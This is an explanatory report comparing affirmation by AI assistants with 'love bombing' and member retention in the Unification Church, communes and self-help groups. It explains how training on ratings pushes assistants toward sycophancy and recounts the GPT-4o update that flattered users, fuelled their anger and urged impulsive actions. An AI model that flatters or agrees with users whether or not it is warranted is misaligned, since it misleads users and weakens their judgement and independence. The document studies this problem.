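# Validation, Emotional Bonding and Dependence in Long-Term Relationships with AI Assistants

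## What validation, bonding and dependence mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Companies sell them for writing, coding and looking things up, but many people also talk to them about their worries, partners and decisions, some every day. The replies tend to be warm and to take the user's side. Sociologists and psychologists have studied something that looks similar in high-commitment groups, which ask for much of their members' time, belief and loyalty. The new religious movements of the 1970s are the usual example, and critics accused some of them of love bombing, or showering newcomers with affection to draw them in. Can an assistant that keeps affirming its user create the kind of dependence that critics accuse these groups of creating?

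### Four different things

People use "validation", "attachment" and "dependence" almost interchangeably, and treat all three as signs that something has gone wrong.

Validation means telling a person that their feelings, views or choices are understandable or right. If a woman tells a chatbot she is hurt because her sister forgot her birthday, and it replies that most people would be, that is validation, and it seems warranted. If the chatbot also agreed, without further evidence, that the sister forgot on purpose, that would be sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm or agree with a user whether or not this is warranted. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts sycophancy by whether the AI affirms a factual claim, a judgement or a feeling. Sycophancy about feelings is the hardest to identify, because nobody can check a feeling the way they can check a date.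 Researchers who run experiments often avoid this problem. For example, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) counts any active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning as sycophantic, deserved or not.

Attachment is an emotional bond. People who are attached seek closeness and feel distress at separation. A man who chats with the same assistant every evening, looks forward to it and feels sad when the company retires the model is attached to it. Most people are attached to their friends in the same way, and attachment alone is not harmful.

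Emotional dependence means needing the AI to manage one's feelings, so that losing it or using it less is hard. The same man is dependent if he can no longer calm down after a bad day at work without opening the app and his attempts to go a week without it keep failing.

Capture is a relationship that keeps a person in it while weakening their ties to other people, their judgement or their ability to leave, whether or not it still benefits them. For example, a student might stop ringing her friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to, trust her decisions only after checking them with it, and go back each time she resolves to stop, while still enjoying the conversations.

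A person can have any of the first three without being captured. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a rough idea of how much more common some of these experiences are than others among Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the survey, 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings and 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. Only 6% said that their chatbot at times discourages them from talking with other people. None of these answers measures dependence or capture directly. Someone who would miss AI a lot may still be able to cope without it, and someone whose judgement has suffered may be unable to report that reliably.

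### Why feeling understood helps

Validation mostly does good between people, though it has a bad name in writing about AI. The psychologist Harry Reis and his colleagues use the term perceived partner responsiveness for a person's sense that someone close understands, values and cares about them. In rough outline, one person says something private, and the other shows that they understand it and think no less of the speaker. The speaker feels safer and says more next time, and the two grow closer.

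The benefits also extend beyond the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues summarize earlier research on human relationships that links feeling understood and supported to better outcomes in how people see themselves, their relationships and the world. One of these outcomes is intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one might be wrong. Affirmation may encourage humility because people who feel accepted have less to defend.

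The word "perceived" is awkward here because, at least at first, what matters is the person's belief about their partner, and text on a screen can produce that belief. In the Elon survey, 43% of users agreed that AI understands them as a person, and 36% that it cares about their well-being. One respondent did not believe that AI cared, but wrote that it was "good at making me feel like it does". The same respondent also saw giving as missing: "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships."

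A good friend will also sometimes disagree. Du and colleagues distinguish empathy from sycophancy in roughly this way: empathy involves working out how things look from the other person's position, while sycophancy only imitates its agreeableness. Steady affirmation from an assistant could therefore bring the usual benefits of feeling understood, or only the pleasant feeling. Finding out which requires experiments, since the definitions cannot settle it.

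### How training on ratings produces sycophancy

A human flatterer usually wants something, but the way companies train AI assistants can lead the assistants to flatter users without any person or machine intending it.

The company first trains a language model on a very large amount of text, then on examples of good answers. Next, it uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard form, people choose between two replies to the same message. Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second program that scores replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people would pick. The assistant then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

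This goes wrong if raters even slightly favour replies that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data which found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Users also tend to pick the model that agrees with them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small lean becomes a large one. In their idealised version of the process, training changes the chance of each reply according to this rule:

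new chance ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how strongly the training favours high scores. In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's false belief in 40% of its replies before this stage and corrects it in the rest. Raters have a slight preference for agreement, choosing the agreeing reply over the correcting one 55 times out of 100. A reward model that fits those choices scores agreement about 0.2 points higher. With the raters' bias unchanged, the trained model agrees 45% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 5 and 83% when β is 10.

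Under the rule, little will also change if the model almost never endorsed the false belief to begin with, because there is hardly anything to amplify. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models favoured agreement on a fair share of prompts, and the gaps in reward shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. However, their work covers agreement with false beliefs, which can be compared with a right answer. Much of what people bring to an assistant for comfort has no right answer, so it is harder to say what the penalty should apply to.

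A second problem is that companies typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated conversations, but people then use them for months, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A rater who sees one exchange cannot mark it down for the effect the fiftieth might have on the user.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes an update to the company's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each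 week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were released together, it is hard to tell how much the new signal contributed to the problem.

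OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off about its behaviour, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, so they had no measurement to support their concern. OpenAI went with the users' response and later described that as "the wrong call". Asking users whether they like a model will not reveal that it pleases them too much.

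### What makes it a long-term relationship

The worry about dependence concerns people who keep returning to an assistant, and three features of current assistants make that easy. Memory lets the system use details from earlier conversations in later ones. Personalisation lets users shape the assistant's manner. In the Elon survey, 28% of users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had given it a name. The assistant is also available at any hour, and it doesn't get tired or have troubles of its own. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey*, a collection of written answers, one user wrote that AI "has learned me" and another that it is "always on standby".

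Du and colleagues add that the user is usually the only person who reads these conversations. In a meeting, by contrast, someone else may react skeptically when a coworker's flattery is excessive.

There is little evidence that memory is the most important of these features, though it may sound like it. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants in their trial to a model with access to their earlier chats. People easily noticed the difference, but it had no effect on most outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood over three weeks by an AI that kept nothing between conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Neither trial ran for more than four weeks, so they don't show what happens when an assistant can draw on two years of someone's conversations.

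### How many people use AI this way

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its participants, a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of the 33% had used a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot sold for many tasks, and only 5% had used a companion app, a product such as Replika that is sold as a friend or partner.

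Newer figures vary considerably, mainly because the survey questions differ. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. About half of the adults did not use chatbots at all, so this is roughly a fifth of chatbot users. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

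The Elon survey, from May 2026, has a much higher headline figure, classing 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". But it counts anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, of which entertainment was by far the most common. About a third of the group, or roughly 9% of US adults online, had used AI to discuss their feelings or things on their mind, which is close to Pew's figure. In Britain, Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users had turned to AI for personal and emotional support. That survey dates from December 2025, and its definition of such support includes asking for help with decisions.

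The gap between 33% in Britain and 10% in the United States is probably due more to the wording of the surveys than to differences between British and American people, and the surveys are too different to show a trend. The 4% who turn to AI for company or comfort every day may matter more to the question of dependence than any of the headline numbers.

The cases from high-commitment groups are the Unification Church's recruitment workshops and a set of communes and self-help groups. This report uses them because researchers measured what happened to members instead of relying on accusations. The six AI cases use different methods, from randomised trials to conversation logs, so that a weakness in one method does not have to determine the conclusion.

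## The Unification Church's recruitment workshops

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954, and his followers came to see him as a new Messiah. It became widely known in the West in the early 1970s, when Moon settled in the United States and gave speeches around the country. The public called its members "Moonies", a name they now find insulting. According to the sociologist Eileen Barker's *The Unification Church* (2018), Western converts were disproportionately young, white, middle-class and well educated. They gave up promising careers to spend long hours raising money and looking for recruits, and Moon might marry them to someone they had met only hours before. Many parents could think of no explanation except brainwashing, and suspicion fell on the residential workshops where the church introduced guests to its beliefs.

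### What a guest met

Guests typically met a friendly stranger in a public place, accepted an invitation to dinner or a talk, and then agreed to go away for a weekend.

In the early 1980s, a weekend at Camp K, a workshop site in the mountains of northern California, included three lectures a day, volleyball, a talent show and a great deal of singing. People sang before and after each lecture, so they started and finished it in a good mood. In the evening the guests and members sat in a circle, and each person named the best part of the day. A guest who had most enjoyed the volleyball would hear the others praise the lecture about Moon, and might decide to mention something loftier. Barker, who also did research at Camp K, recalls that members asked people to recount their dreams before breakfast and then explained what they really meant.

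Guests there slept and ate well, contrary to the popular image of brainwashing. Other workshops were stricter. At one in New York in 1974, the organisers woke everyone at seven for exercises, kept men and women apart and gave five to eight hours of lectures a day.

*Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book on the church, describes how members never left guests alone, gave them no time to reflect and flattered them steadily. Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

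The praise could work even on people who recognised it as a tactic. An anthropologist went to Camp K under a false identity to study the church's methods. When a member told her she was one of the most open people the member had ever met, she recognised the tactic at once but also thought the compliment was true. She found the doctrine ridiculous throughout, but by Sunday she had grown fond of two of the women and felt guilty about deceiving them. She asked the friend who collected her to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies.

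The church's branch around San Francisco Bay, which ran a camp at Boonville, was notorious for hiding its connection with Moon until newcomers had settled in. Sexton reports Barker's finding that 18% of American members realised it was Moon's church only after joining. The branch had become more open by the early 1980s, when its San Francisco centre had a permanent sign and members told visitors straight away that they followed Moon.

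The New York Review of Books recounts the experience of Chris Edwards, a graduate who loved philosophy, went to Boonville and later wrote about it as a critic. He felt himself getting "high from this smiling group". The group let him write home only on cards decorated with clowns and puppies, and a member listened in when he phoned home. By the fourth week he was teaching newcomers, and barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group he was a full-time member. This is one man's account of the church's most secretive branch, but it shaped the public's view of such groups far more than the less dramatic workshops did.

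### Where the term "love bombing" came from

Moon himself spoke of the "love bomb" in a 1978 speech, while praising his members for smiling all the time. In the same year the psychologist Margaret Singer, who worked with former members of such groups, described the groups' displays of affection as a coercive technique. By 1984 the term had negative associations. Barker's *The Making of a Moonie*, the book that Sexton reviewed, has a chapter called "Environmental Control, Deception and 'Love-Bombing'".

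Moon and Singer described the same behaviour but disagreed about its purpose. A member who believed that joining would save a guest's soul could like the guest, mean the compliments and still be trying to recruit them, so the members' motives don't settle the disagreement. Critics were also selective about which warmth they objected to. Some parents hired "deprogrammers", who held converts against their will until they renounced the group. Deprogrammed former members sometimes spoke enthusiastically of the warm, family-like centres where they recovered afterwards, and critics did not usually call that warmth love bombing.

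It is more useful to ask what the affection did to the people who received it.

### How friendship led to belief

The sociologist John Lofland watched the church's first American followers from the inside in 1962 and 1963, when there were only a couple of dozen. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, disguised the group's name, but Breschel, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, identifies it as the Unification Church. Lofland and his co-author Rodney Stark concluded that a person converted fully only if seven conditions came together:

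1. They had felt acute strain for a long time, for example over an unhappy marriage or a failed ambition.
2. They looked for religious answers to their problems, and not psychiatric or political ones.
3. They had found ordinary churches inadequate and were searching for something else.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as moving to a new town or dropping out of college.
5. They formed an emotional bond with at least one member, or already had one.
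6. They had no close ties outside the group, or those ties did not hold them back.
7. They spent time with committed members every day.

People who met the first six conditions came to believe, but they devoted their lives to the group only if they also met the last one. It took 11 months to persuade one woman to leave her flat and move in with the members. Within two months of moving, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

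Converts grew attached to members before they accepted the doctrine, which they still found doubtful or even "way out". Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". A bond outside the group could also prevent conversion. A newly married student was close to converting, but his wife was uncomfortable at the group's meetings. One night, before a prayer meeting, he tearfully announced that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. He stopped believing it only months later.

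Lofland and Stark had full information on just 15 converts. They worked backwards from people who had converted and had only scattered cases of people who had not, which makes it easy to find conditions that all converts seem to share. Breschel notes that Lofland never meant the model for general use. Other movements recruit differently. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that asked less of its members than the Unification Church did. Groups of that kind tend to recruit through their members' existing friends. Weak outside ties may matter mostly when joining means leaving other people behind.

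From about 1972 the church recruited far more systematically. Lofland returned to it in *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977) and this time described the members' methods in five stages. Members picked people up through casual contact in public places, then hooked them with a dinner, plenty of attention and an invitation to a weekend away. There they encapsulated the guests by filling their time and keeping out other people and views. In the loving stage, they surrounded the guests with affection until the guests wanted to belong. Finally, they drew the guests into committing themselves gradually, through longer stays and then work for the church.

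In Lofland's newer account, affection had become an organised stage of recruitment. The account only describes the method, so it cannot establish how much each stage contributed.

### Galanter's 21-day workshops

A 1980 study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter came closer to separating affection from outside ties. He followed 104 guests through a series of American workshops that lasted 21 days for those who finished. He measured how close they felt to the group, how much of its creed they accepted and how strong their ties were to people outside it.

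Out of every 100 guests, 71 left after the first two days. Another 20, about seven in ten of those who had stayed, left before the end, and 9 joined.

The guests who continued after two days felt closer to the group than those who went home, and they accepted more of its creed. By the final decision, however, the 9 who joined were no closer to the group and no more convinced than the 20 who had stayed on for a while and then left. The joiners differed from those who left in having weaker ties to people outside the group.

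Closeness to the group seems to have helped keep people in the workshops, but it was not enough to make them join if they had other people to go back to. Going by Galanter's results, a guest who had just moved to the city and knew hardly anyone would be more likely to join than one with a girlfriend and a close family at home, even if both had become fond of the group and found Moon's teaching plausible. The student who gave up the group for his wife fits this pattern.

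Only about nine of the 104 guests joined, so the comparison at the end depends on very few people. Weak ties may also be a proxy for having few obligations, since people with few close relationships often have no job or household waiting for them either and can more easily try a new life. Galanter also depended on the church's cooperation, which led some critics to doubt how candid the answers in his studies were.

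The effect of the affection is harder still to measure, because every guest received it. The guests differed only in how they responded, and those who already liked the ideas probably liked the people more easily. To find out what the affection added, Galanter would have needed to assign guests at random to either this workshop or one with the same lectures, food and length but polite, reserved hosts. If 29 in 100 had also continued at the reserved workshop, the affection would have made no difference at that stage, but if only 10 had, it would have accounted for most of those who stayed. Nobody ran that comparison, although researchers have since run something like it with AI.

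### Barker's thousand guests

Barker's research in Britain began when a young member complained that a sociologist was going to give a paper on the church based only on press reports and the word of a disaffected former member. Barker replied that the church gave researchers little choice, and he asked whether she would study it herself. She spent about two years negotiating the terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Field reports in *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* that Barker also collected questionnaires from 224 British members and 217 people who had attended workshops.

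Barker tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years (*Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, 2011). Sexton, drawing on Barker's book, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

Other versions of these figures circulate. A passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* says that "fewer than 25%" joined for more than a week and 5% remained after one year. Barker's own account is more reliable and has been consistent. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986), a review of research in the field, also reports that 90% did not join and that most joiners left within two years. Sexton's figures of 10% and 4% fit this, since they mean that six in ten joiners had left. Barker noted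 how close her results were to Galanter's.

Barker also found few signs that the church picked out weak or damaged people. According to Sexton, members were no less educated or mentally healthy than other people, and many came from happy families. When asked about their ideal in life at the time they met the church, they were especially likely to choose the answer that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. Barker concluded that joining was considerably closer to a rational choice than to the result of irresistible brainwashing.

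Critics of such groups, including the psychologist Michael Langone, drew the opposite conclusion from her figures. They pointed out that only about 1% of people at Billy Graham's Christian crusades answer the call to come forward, and those people then go home to their families and jobs. By that standard, a workshop that turns 4% of its guests into full-time members is very effective.

The comparison is a little unfair, because someone who agrees to a residential workshop is already more interested than the average person in a stadium. The 4% had also spent two years in the church by then, which was not entirely due to the workshop. But the critics are right that a method can fail with most people and still be powerful. A salesman who persuaded 4 in every 100 customers to give up their careers would be considered effective. Neither side knows how many of the 4 would have joined after a few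 ordinary conversations about religion, so we can't tell from the yield how much the workshop's methods added.

### The brainwashing dispute

Whether converts had chosen freely mattered at the time because some parents were paying deprogrammers tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap their adult children. This might look like a rescue if the converts had lost the ability to choose, but if they had chosen freely, they were the victims of a serious crime. Barker's findings pointed towards choice, and critics soon called her a "cult apologist".

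Singer was the best-known defender of the brainwashing thesis. Richardson (1993) summarises and rejects her argument in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*. Earlier writers on brainwashing had studied prisoners, whose captors could use force. Singer held that new religions used affection, guilt and group pressure instead, and that these worked better than force because guests at a friendly camp, unlike prisoners, see no enemy to resist.

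Langone put more weight on deception and dependency. The legal scholar Richard Delgado made this argument most clearly. When newcomers arrive, they can still judge the group, but they don't yet know what it is. By the time they find out, in his view, isolation and pressure have damaged their judgement, so they never make an informed choice. His argument fits Boonville better than most other places. Hare Krishna devotees, for example, made little secret of the strict life they were offering. Even where the deception was serious, it seems to have lasted no more than about three weeks, which is a short time to destroy someone's judgement without violence.

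Singer, Goldstein, Langone and three others made their case to the American Psychological Association in the *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*. The association's board rejected the report in May 1987.

Most sociologists in the field disagreed, including Barker, Richardson and Thomas Robbins. Richardson argued that a technique as powerful as the one Singer described should have produced much larger groups. The Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members, and most people who joined new religions soon left. He also argued that the original research on prisoners gave the theory little support. It used small samples, and it suggested that even captors who could use force had mostly changed prisoners' behavior for a while, without lasting effects on their beliefs. Many converts had also gone looking for a new religion, which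 is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were passive victims.

Langone and his allies replied that they had never claimed the methods were irresistible, and that sociologists had caricatured them as saying recruits became robots. They compared the methods to a fishing net, which is still a net even if most of the fish swim through. In their view, influence depended on both the person and the situation.

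This is a reasonable answer to Richardson's point about numbers, but it makes the theory hard to test. If people are judged vulnerable only because they stayed, no joining rate could count against the theory. It needs a way to identify vulnerable people in advance. Galanter's finding about outside ties is a possible start, though having few close relationships is hardly the same as having lost one's free will.

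Both sides also had problems with their evidence. Barker noted in a 1986 review that supporters of the brainwashing thesis relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been through deprogramming, and that deprogrammed members condemned their old groups much more harshly than people who had left on their own. In one influential survey of 426 former members, by Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague, 70% had been through deprogramming and 44% came from the Unification Church. The sociologists needed the groups' permission to do their research, and some, including Barker, accepted invitations to conferences that the church sponsored.

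The joining and leaving rates show that the recruitment technique was not irresistible, but it could still have been manipulative. Someone who hides the name of their church and praises a guest in order to recruit them is manipulating the guest, even if the guest can still go home, as most did. Much of the remaining argument was about whether to call this manipulation coercion.

### Acting like a convert

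Many parents were frightened by how completely their children seemed to have changed. In *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult*, the sociologist Robert Balch (1980) doubted that they had changed so much. He studied a group unrelated to the Unification Church, led by a couple who called themselves Bo and Peep. They taught that UFOs would carry their followers to heaven if they gave up their friends, families and possessions. Balch secretly joined the group for seven weeks in 1975 and later interviewed 36 people who had left.

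The followers looked brainwashed to outsiders. They stared blankly and repeated stock phrases, and their letters home sounded as if strangers had written them. But Balch found that newcomers picked up this behaviour almost at once, sometimes before anyone had tried to teach them the doctrine. Nine other recruits arrived the day he joined, and at first he could not tell them from the existing members. His assigned partner spent her first evening going from campsite to campsite asking about the rules, because she wanted to get everything right.

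Belief came later, if at all, and it fluctuated. The same partner confessed to Balch that she had never felt "in tune" with the beings she was supposed to contact, yet at meetings she described their messages as if she heard them clearly. Another man, whom others considered among the most in tune, kept his piano-tuning tools in his car in case the prophecy failed. A couple who had left camp to prepare spiritually for a public meeting went to see a Robert Redford film instead. Balch concluded that converts first learn a role, and that what looks like a new personality is often a performance.

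This is evidence against the idea that such groups quickly remake people's minds. It also shows a kind of pressure that the word "brainwashing" doesn't describe. Bo and Peep discouraged members from voicing doubts, so each doubter was surrounded by people who seemed certain, some of whom were also pretending. Balch later admitted that in his first talks about the group he had stressed how voluntary it was and almost ignored how its leaders encouraged conformity.

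People could also stay without believing. One 58-year-old man had left his wife and home to join. When he reached the camp, he thought he had put himself at the mercy of "a bunch of flakes". He stayed for a while anyway, because he felt he had burned too many bridges to go back.

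## Communes and self-help groups: why members stay

The Unification Church was much better at getting people to join than at getting them to stay, and it lost most of its British recruits within two years. A weekend of praise and singing can hardly explain why someone is still in a group ten years later.

### What lasting communes asked of their members

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, compared nineteenth-century American communes that lasted with others that soon failed. She studied 30 communes and counted one as successful if it survived at least 25 years, about a generation. She looked for practices that made members want to do what the group needed from them, and sorted these practices into six kinds, which she called commitment mechanisms. The names below come from her 1972 book. In 1968 she had called the last one "surrender".

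| Mechanism | How it binds a member | Example from the communes |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Membership costs something, so the member values it more | Giving up alcohol, tobacco, meat or sex |
| Investment | The member has a stake in the group and loses it by leaving | Signing over all personal property |
| Renunciation | Competing relationships weaken | Strict rules about contact with outsiders |
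| Communion | Members come to feel like one body | Shared work, rituals and regular meetings |
| Mortification | The member lets go of an older, more private self | Confession, and criticism from other members |
| Transcendence | The member finds meaning and direction in the group | A comprehensive ideology and revered leaders |

The lasting communes tended to use all six more, according to Twaddle's summary of Kanter's book in *Group Mechanisms and Group Cohesion* (1982). For example, 57% of the lasting communes had special terms for outsiders, while none of the failed ones did. In 63% of the lasting communes, members spent more than two-thirds of the day with the group, compared with 23% of the failed ones.

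Of the mechanisms Kanter described, only communion has much to do with warmth, and the practices she counted under it were mostly shared time and work. The others concern what members give up, hand over or believe. Investment, for example, would have given a farmer who had signed his land over to a commune a reason to stay even if he was miserable, because he would have had nothing to live on if he left.

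Sacrifice can also keep members in a group, although it might be expected to drive them away. Kanter's explanation was that people who have given up a lot for something persuade themselves that it was worth it. Twaddle cites a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills that supports this. People who went through a severe and embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more than people who joined more easily, although the discussion was very boring. However, the experiment involved only one discussion, whereas Kanter's communes expected decades of commitment.

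Kanter's comparison also has weaknesses, several of which *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) collects from other scholars. Kanter coded a commune as celibate even if it had been celibate for only part of its history. She also counted mechanisms without measuring how strong each one was, so nobody can tell which of them helped communes last. With only 30 communes in the sample, 57% of the lasting ones may mean as few as four out of seven.

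The sociologist John Hall reanalysed her data and found that a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers were both closely linked to commitment. The Amana Colonies in Iowa, for instance, began with German and Dutch migrants who belonged to the same small sect. They had reasons to stay together and apart from their neighbours, whatever rules they adopted. Devotion may also have come before the demands, since a commune whose members are already devoted can ask more of them without losing them.

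Later studies only partly agree with Kanter. The review *The Success of American Communes* reports that Hugh Gardner found the same pattern in newer communes: the more successful ones required greater commitment. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) collected data on the demands that 83 nineteenth-century communes made. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, the demands that best kept communes going were hard to fake, such as wearing a uniform or surrendering possessions. Sacrifice may therefore help communes last simply by putting off half-hearted people, without making anyone more devoted.

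Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. They found that a commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land predicted its survival, rather than joining fees, shared income or shared meals, which resemble Kanter's mechanisms. Owning land may help a commune last because a landlord can end one by raising the rent. Religion had no significant direct effect, although almost all earlier researchers had found it important.

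Survival, Kanter's measure, is also a poor measure of whether a commune is good for its members, as Rubin and colleagues point out. A commune might last 25 years because people flourish there or because they have nowhere else to go. Rubin and colleagues therefore surveyed existing communities about how satisfied they were, and concluded that the way a community makes decisions matters most. But they measured satisfaction with 13 ratings of the decision-making process, which nearly guaranteed that result.

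### Affection and the relief effect

Affection seems to matter once people have joined. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki asked commune members whom they loved, and found that those named most often were the least likely to leave. Bader and colleagues quote his conclusion that the love a person received was "the most powerful single predictor" of leaving. The causation may partly run the other way, because people who are already close to leaving tend to be harder to love.

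Galanter, who ran the study of the 21-day workshops, proposed that closeness keeps people in a group through what he called the relief effect. A lonely or unhappy person grows close to the members, accepts their beliefs and feels less distressed. This relief rewards the person for coming closer, so they come closer still. But the relief lasts only while they keep up their ties and behave as the group expects. If they drift away, the distress returns, and the quickest way to relieve it is to go back.

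He first saw signs of this in the Divine Light Mission, a movement led by a young Indian guru. Members reported fewer symptoms of distress after joining, and those who felt closest to the group reported the largest drop.

Much of this also describes ordinary relationships. A widow who feels less lonely after Sunday lunch with her daughter will probably go again the next week, and nobody would call that a trap. Galanter's account is more troubling where the group relieves distress it helped cause. In *"Moonies" get married*, he followed up 305 long-standing members of the Unification Church who were engaged. Three years later, 85% had married the partner Moon chose for them and 95% were still active in the church. The arrangement was hard on them, but close ties to the church appeared to offset the distress.

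The 95% figure is weak evidence about members in general, because these people had already stayed for a long time. Members who went against the church's expectations were more distressed than the rest, as the relief effect predicts, but unhappy people may also be more likely to break the rules.

Former members provide a better test. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), Galanter studied 66 people who had left, 36% of whom said they had serious emotional problems afterward. An average of 3.8 years after leaving, they seemed to have settled down. Their well-being was higher than that of current members and about the same as that of people who had never joined. Distress may well return when a member leaves, but for most of these people it did not last.

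*Cults and New Religious Movements* is more pessimistic and says that people who leave after several years usually go back because they struggle to adjust without the group. Galanter's sample shows that long-term recovery was possible, but it cannot rule out that most leavers went back, because anyone who had would no longer have counted as a former member.

### Did members feel better for joining?

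The best-known evidence that joining relieved distress comes from *The "Moonies"* (Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues, 1979), a 216-question survey of a representative sample of 237 current members of the Unification Church. Members recalled significantly more distress before their conversion than after it, and about nine in ten remembered feeling better immediately after joining than immediately before. Yet their current well-being was below the average for people of the same age and sex outside the church.

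Both results could be accurate. If members had joined at a low point and then partly recovered, they would be better off than before and still worse off than their peers. But the first result depends on members' memories, and a woman who believes that Moon rescued her from a meaningless life has a reason to remember that life as bleak. She may also tell researchers what the group expects her to say, much as Balch's partner did when she described messages from beings she had never managed to contact.

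The comparison with outsiders doesn't have this problem, because it used how members felt at the time. Any wish to make the church look good would have raised members' scores, so they probably did feel worse than the outsiders. This doesn't show that the church made them unhappy, because the researchers matched the two groups on age and sex but not on how distressed they had been a few years earlier.

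One way to check whether members really had been unhappy before they joined is to look at the people who joined after the workshops Galanter studied, whose state of mind he measured at the time. They too had lower well-being than the former members he studied later. This fits the idea that recruits start out unhappy, but the group had only nine people.

Researchers can also ask about events, which are harder to misremember than moods. About 30% of the members in the 1979 survey said they had received psychological counselling before they joined. That is hard to interpret without knowing how common counselling was among similar young Americans. The figure among Barker's British members was only 7%.

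Many of the American members had plausibly been unhappy before they joined, but the survey cannot show how much the church helped, because some would have recovered anyway. Lofland and Stark found that converts often met the group at a turning point, and people who join any group during a bad year are likely to feel better the next year. To measure the church's effect, researchers would have needed to follow equally unhappy people who did not join.

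### The same closeness in self-help groups

Galanter was struck by how much the religious movements had in common with Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), where people who want to stop drinking meet regularly to support one another. He surveyed doctors with addictions who had joined AA during residential treatment, on average about two years earlier. Their feelings of closeness to other members were about as strong as those he had measured in the religious movements.

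AA also uses several of Kanter's mechanisms. Members give up alcohol, admit their past wrongs to someone else and trust in a higher power. *Taking the Pledge* (1987), which draws on Kanter's work, describes commitment in AA as a funnel in which the group gradually asks for more as members put more into it. Lofland described the last stage of the Unification Church's recruitment in similar terms.

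Recovery, Inc., a self-help organisation for people with psychiatric problems, has no religious creed, but an outsider might easily think it did. Members follow a strict format at meetings and read aloud from its psychiatrist founder's works, almost as if they were scripture. When Galanter and his colleagues surveyed the group, members reported strong ties to it and considerably fewer symptoms than before they joined.

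The more troubling part of the relief effect appears even in AA. The group presses people to stop drinking, which distresses them, and closeness to other members then relieves that distress. A man who misses a month of meetings may feel much worse and hurry back. The relief effect alone barely distinguishes him from a member of the Unification Church.

The difference lies partly in what a member knows when he joins. AA is open about wanting its members to stop drinking, and that is normally why they come. At Boonville, guests could grow fond of their hosts before learning which church they belonged to. Openness lets newcomers decide whether they want what a group offers, though a group can also be open about very harmful demands.

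Leaving AA is also much easier. A full-time member who left the Unification Church might need a new home, job and friends all at once, while an AA member who stops going can usually keep the same job and family. As with Kanter's investment mechanism, freedom to leave depends on what a member would lose as well as on whether anyone would stop them.

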